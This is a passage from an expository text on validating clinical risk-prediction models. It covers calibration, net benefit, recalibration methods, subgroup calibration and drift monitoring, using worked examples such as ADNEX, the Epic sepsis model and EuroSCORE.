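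A constrained model passes a direction test by construction, so passing is no evidence that it has learned the right relationship. In the bladder cancer model, the constraints almost eliminated the effect of stage instead of making predicted risk rise clearly with it. Stage fell to 17th of 18 attributes in importance and carcinoma in situ to last, and the model recovered the lost information from other attributes. This may be safer than a reversed effect, as Abbas and colleagues believe, but the resulting curve is nearly flat, and a doctor who expects the model to take stage into account would be mistaken.

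Constraints do the most harm when both low and high values are dangerous. If body temperature is the only attribute and a developer requires that predicted risk never fall as temperature rises, the model can at best give cold patients the same risk as patients with normal temperatures.

| Temperature | Patients | Deaths | Observed risk | Constrained model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34°C | 100 | 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
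| 37°C | 800 | 40 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 40°C | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15% |

At a threshold of 10%, the model would miss all 100 cold patients, who are the most likely to die. Its calibration curve would look perfect, because 60 of the 900 patients with a predicted risk of 6.7% die.

The developer can avoid this by replacing temperature with two attributes, degrees below normal and degrees above normal, and requiring the risk to rise with each. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* uses a similar solution for blood pressure, constraining only the patient's lowest systolic pressure, so a separate attribute for the highest pressure could still raise the risk. Both approaches require the developer to know beforehand that the risk is U-shaped and roughly where it is lowest.

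## Validation in new patients, recalibration and the effect on decisions

External validation uses real patients whose outcomes are known, so it can show whether, among a hospital's own patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% have the outcome. The tests in the last section cannot show this because altered records have no known outcomes. The validation data also show whether decisions based on the model would have been better than decisions made without it.

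### ADNEX in 894 women

ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model, is based on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues used a later group of 894 women, recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had cancer.

| Measure | Value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.17 to 1.29 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.01 |
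| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.072 to 0.117 |

The slope is close to 1, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right, but the risks were too low overall. The O:E ratio implies that ADNEX predicted about 353 cancers when there were 434. An intercept of 0.81 means that the true odds were about 2.25 times the predicted odds, so roughly 20% of women with a predicted risk of 10% had cancer. A reader who saw only the slope and the AUROC would probably miss this and take ADNEX for a well-calibrated model.

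The calibration curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, so ADNEX underestimated risk at nearly every level. The average predicted risk was 9 percentage points below the proportion of women with cancer, and the ECE was also about 9 points. These two figures can match only if nearly all the errors were in the same direction, as the curve shows.

### Net benefit

Every woman in the study was going to have an operation, and the decision was between advanced surgery, which suits a malignant tumour, and conservative surgery. These are the results at a threshold of 10%:

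| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Predicted risk below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Net benefit puts the two kinds of error on one scale. For n patients and a decision threshold t,

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At 10%, the weight t ÷ (1 − t) is 1/9, matching the trade-off of nine unneeded operations for each needed one. For ADNEX this gives

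414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Advanced surgery for everyone would score 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.428, and advanced surgery for no one would score 0.

The gap between 0.443 and 0.428 is easier to interpret when converted into patients. Compared with advanced surgery for all, using ADNEX would spare 296 women with benign tumours an unneeded advanced operation, but 20 women with cancer would get the wrong surgery. If nine avoided operations count as much as one cancer treated properly, the 296 are worth 33 cancers treated properly. Subtracting the 20 leaves a net gain of 13 among 894 women, or about 14 per 1,000. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’* does the same conversion for a model of surgical complications, where an advantage of 0.8 per 1,000 patients equals about 8 more true positives in 10,000 operations, with no more false positives.

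A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Only thresholds that a doctor might reasonably use matter. For ADNEX those run from 5% to 40%, and throughout that range the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one.

### How a model can be worse than no model

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit in a way that shows when a model fails:

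net benefit = (share of patients flagged ÷ (1 − t)) × (event rate among flagged patients − t)

A flagged patient is one whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold. The formula is positive only if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold. A model beats treating everyone only if the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold. ADNEX meets both conditions at a 10% threshold, since 72% of the flagged women had cancer and 6% of the others did.

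Miscalibration near the threshold can violate either condition. The two invented models below are for the hospital that sends a nurse to patients with a 30-day risk of 10% or more. Each was tested on 1,000 patients.

| | Model that underestimates | Model that overestimates |
|---|---|---|
| Patients not flagged | 500 at 4%, of whom 12% died | 800 at 2%, of whom 1% died |
| Patients flagged | 500 at 20%, of whom 40% died | 200 at 15%, of whom 8% died |
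| Net benefit of the model, per 1,000 | 167 | −4 |
| Net benefit of visiting everyone | 178 | −84 |
| Net benefit of visiting no one | 0 | 0 |

Both models rank their patients correctly. Yet the first hospital would do better to visit everyone than to follow its model, because even the unflagged patients have a risk above 10%. The second would do better to visit no one. Hoessly explains that underestimating risk tends to make a model worse than treating all patients the same way when the decision threshold is below the overall event rate, and that overestimating risk tends to do so when the threshold is above that rate.

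Hoessly fitted a model to data from real, seriously ill hospital patients, using only age and average blood pressure as predictors. This model too was worse than treating everyone at thresholds between about 10% and 23%. In a small sample, an event rate can also fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance, so a dip in a decision curve is a reason to check the number of patients as well as the model.

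### Four ways to recalibrate

If a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are wrong, a hospital can keep the model and adjust its output. To do this, the hospital needs a sample of its own patients with known outcomes. The sample size required depends on how much the adjustment method has to estimate.

| Method | Adjustment | What it can correct | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
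| Intercept updating | logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk) | Risks that are too high or too low overall | 1 |
| Logistic recalibration | logit(new risk) = c + b × logit(old risk) | Overall height and spread | 2 |
| Temperature scaling | logit(new risk) = logit(old risk) ÷ T | Spread around 50% | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase that never goes down | Any error that keeps the order of patients | One per step |

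Updating the intercept needs the least data. In the covid-19 example described earlier, estimating the slope precisely required more than twice as many patients as estimating the O:E ratio precisely. Updating the intercept is also the natural correction after a developer has balanced the training data. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, trained on oversampled data, that predicted about 19 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Updating the intercept moved the O:E ratio from 0.054 to 1.00 and the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. The slope stayed at 0.94 because changing the intercept does not affect it. The interval for the new O:E ratio still ran from 0.50 to 2.00, so the corrected risks could be wrong by a factor of two. The model still overestimated the highest risks, and above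 a threshold of 28% it was no better than treating no one.

The statistician David Cox proposed logistic recalibration in 1958. Machine-learning researchers use a similar method called Platt scaling, which also fits a logistic curve to an algorithm's raw scores, even if these are not probabilities.

Temperature scaling is popular for neural networks, which are often overconfident. A temperature T above 1 moves risks towards 50%, a T below 1 moves them away from it, and a risk of exactly 50% never changes. The method would therefore do little for ADNEX, whose risks needed to go up both below and above 50%.

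Isotonic regression makes the weakest assumptions and needs the most patients. In a small sample, the lowest step may contain no events, and every patient on it then gets a predicted risk of exactly 0%. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* warns that flexible methods can overfit. It proposes logistic recalibration, which estimates only two numbers, with more weight given to patients whose observed risk is near the decision threshold. The weighting makes the estimates less precise because patients far from the threshold count for less.

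The same paper describes a way to check whether recalibration is worthwhile before doing it. Recalibrating a model keeps patients in the same order, so it affects decisions in the same way as moving the cut-off on the original risks. The analyst can therefore hold the harms and benefits fixed and plot the net benefit at every cut-off. The peak of the plot estimates the highest net benefit that any recalibration could achieve, and the difference between the peak and the current net benefit estimates the net benefit lost to miscalibration.

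Recalibration in one group of patients may not carry over to another. The surgical model mentioned above was recalibrated with splines. In external hospitals, its calibration intercepts were close to 0 for every outcome, and its slopes for death in hospital were 0.98 to 0.99. But for other complications, including acute kidney injury, slopes were as low as 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, a tenfold difference in predicted odds corresponds to a threefold difference in true odds.

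### Why ADNEX became less accurate

Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX and calculated everything again at the 10% threshold.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity (share of benign tumours not flagged) | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Classification accuracy | 79.4% | 69.1% |
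| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease. Anyone choosing between the two versions by F1 or accuracy would have kept the miscalibrated one.

Recalibration lowered accuracy but slightly raised net benefit because the two measures weight errors differently. It raised the predicted risks, and the sensitivities and specificities imply that it moved 118 women from below 10% to above it. Of these, 13 (11%) had cancer and 105 did not, so a surgeon who offers advanced surgery at a risk of 10% should offer it to this group. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points because it gives the 105 new errors and 13 corrections equal weight. Net benefit weights each unneeded operation as a ninth of a missed cancer, so the change is equivalent to detecting 13 − 105/9 = 1.3 more cancers.

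Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which would suit a surgeon whose decision threshold was 50%. At a threshold of 10%, accuracy is an improper measure, because a model can score higher with wrong probabilities than with the true ones. The Brier score, which improved, is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is best only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

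The researchers tested the recalibrated model on the same women they had used to recalibrate it, so its O:E ratio was bound to be 1.00. But they estimated only two parameters from 894 patients, so overfitting can explain little of the improvement in the Brier score.

### Whether to find the cause first

Recalibrating ADNEX did not require knowing why it had underestimated the risk in these women. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to the habit of recalibrating a model without asking why it is miscalibrated. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence, built at Hospital A, that is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Hospital B recalibrates it. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong and the original would have been right.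 If Hospital B's grading is unusual, other hospitals that adopt the recalibrated model will be worse off than with the original.

One real example is a model for prostate biopsies. Its developers used data from a study in which researchers asked every man about cancer in his family. In ordinary clinics, doctors tend to record a family history only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in the clinic than in the study. Adding a constant to everyone's score would not correct this error, but any clinic that understands the cause can allow for it without collecting new data.

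Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every site can validate its own models. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and a unit that small would take years to collect enough sepsis cases.

Still, they admit that a hospital may lack the expertise and data to find a cause, and they accept recalibration once someone has investigated, even if the cause is only partly understood. In the meantime, patients receive inaccurate risk estimates. For an error as large as ADNEX's, a provisional correction seems better than continuing to tell women their risk is 10% when it is nearer 20%, as long as the hospital records its reasons and reviews the correction when its practices change.

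### Seven algorithms and one diabetes question

Doctors find it hard to tell whether an adult with diabetes has type 1, which needs insulin, or type 2, which often doesn't. In *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained seven algorithms on 960 patients from Exeter, using seven attributes such as age at diagnosis, body mass index and an antibody test. They tested the models on 504 patients from the Oxford area, 105 of whom had type 1.

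| Algorithm | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.039 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 1.00 | −0.031 |
| Support vector machine | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.028 |
| Regression splines (MARS) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.081 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.065 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.93 | 0.98 | −0.005 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.50 | 0.046 |

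By AUROC there is almost nothing to choose between them. The slopes differ a great deal. When the nearest-neighbours model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio was about 31. With only 105 cases of type 1, a difference such as 0.90 against 1.00 could easily be chance, but one as large as 0.80 against 1.50 probably is not. (The text of the paper states that logistic regression slightly underestimated the risk of type 1 on average, but the paper's own table shows a slight overestimate.)

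Type 1 diabetes was more common in Oxford (21%) than in Exeter (14%), yet every calibration intercept was close to 0. The Oxford patients were younger at diagnosis, leaner and more likely to have the antibodies, so the models could predict higher risks for them. A difference in prevalence does not ruin calibration if the models' inputs account for it.

The decision curves show that the effect of a calibration error depends on the risks at which it occurs. Logistic regression did as well as or better than the other models at most thresholds, but did worse at high ones because it overestimated risks above about 85%. Few doctors would wait for a risk that high before prescribing insulin, because untreated type 1 diabetes can be fatal, while unneeded insulin is expensive and a nuisance. Most would prescribe at a much lower threshold, where this error changes no decisions.

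The patients were all white European, and the researchers had to exclude people whose diabetes type they could not establish, mostly because the diabetes was too recent. The study measured calibration only in people whose diagnosis had become clear with time, although a doctor would most want help with newly diagnosed patients.

### A kidney model that failed completely

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the worst result. Eniolade trained five kinds of model to detect chronic kidney disease, using a public dataset of 400 patients from India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. Training used 279 patients, recalibration 60 and testing 61. All five models had an AUROC of 1.00 on the test patients, and the best version of each had an ECE of 0.022 or less. Eniolade then applied these versions to 97 patients from a Boston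 hospital, 23 of whom had the disease. The AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and the ECEs rose to between 0.68 and 0.76.

If a model had given every Boston patient the Indian disease rate of 62.5%, its ECE would have been about 0.39. Giving every patient a risk of 100% would have raised it to 0.763. The logistic regression's ECE was 0.761, so it must have given nearly every patient a risk close to 100%. Eniolade also used conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses meant to include the right one 90% of the time. For logistic regression, every set contained a single diagnosis and 23.7% of them were right, the same result as diagnosing kidney disease in every patient.

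Eniolade attributes the collapse to the difference in disease rates and to seven of the 24 inputs, which were missing in Boston and had to be filled with typical Indian values. Neither seems enough to explain it. The Boston data included creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, and Eniolade used it to define who had the disease. A model that used creatinine properly should have ranked these patients well.

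Mismatched inputs may partly explain the failure. Albumin in the training data is a grade from 0 to 5, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chronic Kidney Disease* (2015). Brett, in *Chronic kidney disease dataset*, notes that it is measured in urine, where a high grade is a sign of kidney damage. Eniolade took albumin from the Boston laboratory records, apparently along with the blood tests. A healthy level in blood is around 4 grams per decilitre, which a model trained on urine grades would treat as severe disease. Brett also presumes that the Indian blood pressures are diastolic, the lower of the two usual readings, whereas Eniolade used systolic pressures in Boston. Nobody has confirmed that these mismatches caused the failure, but they would push the predictions in the direction observed.

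So the study is poor evidence of how much calibration usually worsens in a new hospital, and Eniolade fairly calls it a stress test rather than an external validation. It is better evidence that models with near-perfect internal results can still fail because of errors in preparing the data. The hospital could have caught this error before any outcomes were known, because a histogram of the predicted risks would have shown nearly everyone near 100%. With an AUROC near 0.5, recalibration could at best have given every patient a risk of about 24%, which would not have made the models useful.

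The study also shows how unreliable recalibration is with 60 patients. Platt scaling raised the ECE of the support vector machine from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suggests that this happened because the true risk did not rise steadily with the model's scores. That cannot be the reason in the test data, where the AUROC of 1.00 means that every patient with the disease scored higher than every patient without it.

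### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall and still lead to bad decisions for some groups. In the earlier example, 200 patients had a predicted risk of 30%, but 40% of those with diabetes died and 20% of those without. At a threshold of 25%, the hospital treats all 200, and the overall net benefit is positive. But the 100 patients without diabetes include 20 true positives and 80 false positives. With each false positive weighted by 1/3, the total for this group is −6.7, so it would be better off if the hospital treated none of them. Hoessly makes the general point that moderate calibration protects against harm only on average over all patients.

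A model that is miscalibrated for some groups can be recalibrated for each group separately. Researchers did this with the Framingham model of heart disease, which overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. They replaced the model's average risk factors and event rate with each group's own. Swaminathan and colleagues object that changing the intercept for an ethnic group amounts to adding race to the model, which most researchers now reject without a strong causal reason.

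Separate recalibration also becomes awkward when groups overlap, since a patient can be over 65, female and diabetic at once. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that covers overlapping groups. For every group G on a chosen list and every predicted risk r, it requires

|P(Y = 1, given p = r and membership of G) − r| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, such as 0.05. An algorithm can reach it step by step. It looks for a group and a risk level where the gap exceeds α, shifts those patients' risks by the size of the gap, and searches again. Shifting a share w of all patients by a gap d lowers the Brier score on the development data by w × d², and since the score cannot fall below 0, the process has to end if the algorithm ignores very small groups. In the diabetes example it would move one half of the patients to 40% and the other half to 20%. Unlike ordinary recalibration, this changes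 the order of patients, so it can improve the AUROC as well.

The difficulty is having enough data, since ten groups and ten risk levels make 100 combinations. In a group of 50 patients, as in the earlier ECE example, chance alone typically shifts the observed frequency by more than 5 percentage points, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 5 points would often adjust for differences that were due only to chance. Eniolade's checklist has a similar weakness. It requires the ECE to differ by less than 0.05 between subgroups, even those with as few as 10 patients, where chance alone would routinely produce a larger difference.

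### Language models and tabular foundation models

Newer kinds of model complicate validation because it is less clear what counts as the finished model. For example, a doctor can ask a large language model for a patient's risk as a percentage, or a developer can read off the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as the answer to a question about the patient. The two figures may differ, and either may change with the wording of the question. Recalibration works on both because it needs only predictions and outcomes, but the result applies only to the wording and model version used.

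A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a vast number of tables, often artificial ones. A hospital supplies records of past patients with their outcomes, and the network uses them as examples to predict a new patient's risk, with no further training. Replacing these records changes the predictions, so a validation study has to treat the records as part of the model. If the hospital picked equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, the predicted risks could well be too high, as they are after balancing a training set.

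According to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers scores, machine learning and language models for appendicitis in children, studies often ignore calibration and seldom report decision curves.

### Whether net benefit makes calibration checks unnecessary

Miscalibration that affects decisions already lowers net benefit. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, among all recalibrated versions of a model that ranks risk correctly, the one with the highest net benefit is calibrated at the decision threshold. Errors away from the threshold, like those of the diabetes regression above 85%, do not reduce net benefit. One could therefore argue that a hospital with a fixed threshold needs only the decision curve, because a model with higher net benefit than the alternatives is calibrated well enough, and good calibration would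 not justify using a model without that advantage.

*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* reports that poor calibration in particular groups of patients lowered the models' net benefit but hardly changed the difference in net benefit between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways.

Net benefit alone does not show why a model performs poorly. A low value may come from poor ranking, which takes better predictors to fix, or from miscalibration, which a hospital may be able to fix by re-estimating an intercept and a slope. A model can also have a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and treating no one, yet fall well short of what it could achieve. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC, a calibration curve, net benefit and the distribution of predicted risks, because the first two help developers improve the model and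 net benefit helps those deciding whether to use it.

The ADNEX results support their view. Net benefit at a 10% threshold was 0.443 before recalibration and 0.444 after, so recalibration makes almost no difference if surgeons apply that threshold strictly. But doctors' thresholds for this decision vary widely, and many women will want to know their risk before they agree to an operation. A woman who would choose advanced surgery at a risk of 15% would decline it if told her risk was 10%, even though the rate among women like her was about 20%.

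## Models in use: drift and the effect of treatment on calibration

A hospital may use a model for years after validating it, while the hospital's patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Doctors also act on the model's predictions, which changes the outcomes later used to check them.

### A readmission score over three years

The Cleveland Clinic's readmission score resembles the invented model for the woman with pneumonia. It is a logistic regression that uses 18 attributes, including recent admissions and emergency visits, to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. *Implementation Experience with a 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk Score* (Misra-Hebert, Felix and colleagues, 2022) covers the score's use from its launch in April 2017 to September 2020, over 600,872 discharges from 11 hospitals in Ohio and Florida.

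The AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.72 in a test on 2016 patients before the launch, and it changed little from year to year. The average predicted risk was 18.2%, but 15.9% of patients returned, an O:E ratio of 0.87. The score overestimated most at high risks, and at one hospital it overestimated for nearly everyone. The researchers pooled data from the whole period to draw their calibration curves, so the curves cannot show whether calibration drifted.

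The paper concludes that the score performed well, which seems generous because its Brier score was 0.13, and predicting 15.9% for every patient would also have scored 0.13.

### Live and simulated use in German hospitals

Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, logged the live predictions of models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury in three German hospitals during the first half of 2021. The average AUROC at discharge was 0.942, compared with 0.948 on older records. On the day of admission, when a warning is more useful, it was 0.83 on both live and older data. When models trained at one hospital were run on another's live data, the average at discharge fell to 0.863. The researchers measured only discrimination, and they use "calibration" to mean training a model on a hospital's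 own data.

Several of the same researchers later looked for drift at two of these hospitals. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) simulated models in use by training them on records up to 2017 or 2018 and testing them on each later year up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly for any condition. The calibration curves for kidney injury also held steady, but at the hospital in Nürtingen those for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks. The ECE did not clearly rise, presumably because few patients had predicted risks that high.

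The sepsis model at Nürtingen also raised more and more alerts:

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.7% | 11.9% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.5% | 13.1% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.2% | 14.7% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.7% | 17.2% | 0.956 |

Alerts became 45% more common while sepsis did not. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think this was probably because staff recorded more observations per patient each year. They found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the drift did not affect the models' usefulness. However, at the alert threshold of about 2.7%, net benefit gives a false alarm only 1/36 the weight of a detected case. If the 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients were all false, they would reduce net benefit only as much as missing 1.5 cases of sepsis, though the nurses who had to answer them might give false alarms more weight.

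### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' electronic health record software includes a sepsis model that scores every patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression. The second, from 2022, combines many decision trees. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

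Outside researchers have tested both versions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of the first version in the university's patients. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied the same version in Houston in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used scores that the second version calculated without showing them to staff.

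| Evaluation | Version and setting | Result | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | First; 77,000 patients | AUROC 0.87 over the whole stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, 0.53 before anyone ordered a blood culture | Not reported |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | First; 145,885 visits to two emergency departments, 2023 | Alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within six hours, and 7.6% of alerts were right | Not measured |
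| Wong and colleagues | Second; 227,091 visits and stays in four US health systems, 2023 to 2025 | AUROC 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version | Plotted for each system |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second; 31,951 visits and stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, August to October 2024 | AUROC 0.86 per patient, 0.62 per prediction | Not measured |

The fall in AUROC from 0.87 to 0.53 in Michigan suggests that the first version mostly detected that doctors already suspected sepsis. A high score is little help to a doctor who has already ordered a blood culture. In Houston, the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began. The second version did better, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 even when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

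Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one in a per-patient analysis, and 24 in a per-prediction analysis of the same patients. The per-patient analysis uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The per-prediction analysis tests, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to the question a doctor faces when an alert appears.

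Calibration is the least examined part of the model's record. Wong and colleagues write that several earlier studies found the first version poorly calibrated, but they put their own calibration plots for the second version in a supplement and give no numbers. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the score is not an absolute probability, though a doctor who sees 37 on a scale of 0 to 100 could easily take it for one. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, only 25% of the patients whose score reached 37 had sepsis. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Emory would need an alert threshold of 37 and Michigan one of 14, even though each had adjusted the model to its own past patients.

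### Why calibration drifts while ranking holds

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a clear example of drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of the period (2001) | End of the period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
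| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O:E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Over the decade the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. The patients got older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so the predicted risks rose. Surgery and aftercare probably improved at the same time, so fewer patients died. If better care halves everyone's odds of death, frail patients will still die more often than healthy ones. A model that ranked them correctly before will still do so, but all its predicted risks will be too high.

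A change in case mix (the kinds of patient a hospital treats) harms calibration when patients change in ways the model's inputs do not capture. In the diabetes study, the inputs did capture the differences between Exeter and Oxford. Case mix can also affect how well a model ranks patients by risk. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, among nine hospitals, the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

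A model can appear to lose calibration when only the records change. At the second German hospital, in Bad Oeynhausen, recorded delirium became more common as staff made an effort to recognise it. A model trained on the earlier records would have seemed to underestimate the risk even if delirium itself had become no more common. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that coding also explains which of their calibration curves moved. They identified sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes, which depend on hospital habits, and kidney injury from fixed laboratory criteria.

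Much of the interest in drift goes back to Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built models from admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the AUROC stayed near 0.75 while kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven methods on admissions to the same hospital system. It found less drift in random forests and neural networks than in regressions, but calibration deteriorated with every method.

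### Monitoring and false alarms

The simplest way to watch for drift is to redraw the calibration curve at intervals using only recent patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes such a system for covid-19 patients in New York City. After every 500 new patients, the system checks calibration in the latest 2,000 and updates the model if the miscalibration passes a set limit. The updated models always outperformed the originals.

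The right window size depends on how common the outcome is. In Wong and colleagues' data, 3.3% of visits and stays involved sepsis, so a window of 2,000 would include about 66 cases, well below the 200 recommended earlier for a flexible curve. A window of 6,000 would include about enough cases, but it would be slow to show a sudden change, because patients from before the change would long outnumber those from after it.

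A drift alarm checks a model's predictions one patient at a time. One common type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), is a running total of predicted risk minus outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. If a patient with a 12% predicted risk survives, the total rises by 0.12, and if the patient dies, it falls by 0.88. The total fluctuates around zero if the model is calibrated and climbs steadily if the predicted risks are too high. The alarm sounds when the total passes a set limit. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* recommends research on a related approach called prequential testing, which economic forecasters already use.

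Chance variation can look like drift in any of these checks. Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients every three months, and a perfectly calibrated model gives each of them a 12% risk of death. The hospital should expect 120 deaths, but the number will fall between about 100 and 140 in 95% of three-month periods. If the hospital recalibrates whenever the O:E ratio is below 0.9 or above 1.1, it will do so about once a year because of chance alone.

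Updating a model unnecessarily can worsen its calibration. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which, when the event rate stayed constant, every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating did. When the event rate changed steadily, the intercept of the model that was not updated drifted further from zero at each check, and updating largely prevented this.

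The choice of trigger also affects whether drift is detected. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan with a calibration review every quarter and a new validation if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. The AUROC trigger would have missed the drift in the kidney-injury models, whose AUROC stayed near 0.75. Prevalence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, a relative fall of 19%, so the prevalence trigger would have caught the drift if "10%" means a relative change, but not if it means 10 percentage points.

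When drift is real, recalibration is usually a better first response than retraining. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting the whole model never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it. Retraining makes sense when the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk, for example because a new treatment works for some patients but not others. Davis and colleagues advise hospitals to keep to an annual or twice-yearly schedule and also respond to periods of rapid drift.

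### A model that looks wrong because it helped

All this monitoring assumes that outcomes show whether the predictions were right. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of some complication for 100 patients and a 10% risk for another 100. The hospital treats the first group, which halves their risk.

| | Nobody acts on the model | The hospital treats the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 patients at 40% | 40 | 20 |
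| Events among the 100 patients at 10% | 10 | 10 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Treatment guided by the model has prevented 20 complications, but the model now looks badly calibrated and poor at ranking patients by risk. It would look even worse if the treatment were more effective. A hospital that mistook this for drift might recalibrate the predicted risk from 40% to 20%. If its treatment threshold is 30%, the next 100 such patients would go untreated, and 40 of them would have the complication.

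This may have happened to some extent in Cleveland. The clinic used high readmission scores as one criterion for offering home visits after discharge, and the model overestimated risk most at high scores. Misra-Hebert and colleagues worry that the programme might therefore reach patients who don't need it. But successful visits would also make the model appear to overestimate risk, because they would prevent readmissions, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

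Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. For the flagged patients,

event rate without the model = observed event rate − (model's effect on the overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, using the model lowered the overall event rate from 25% to 15%, an effect of −0.10, and the model flagged half of the patients. The corrected rate is 0.20 − (−0.10 ÷ 0.5) = 0.40, which matches the prediction. In the researchers' simulations, the corrected measures stayed close to the true values even when the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40%.

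The −0.10 is hard to know because the hospital has to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it. This estimate will be wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used with the Epic model. To correct a whole calibration curve, the hospital would need the treatment's effect at each level of risk.

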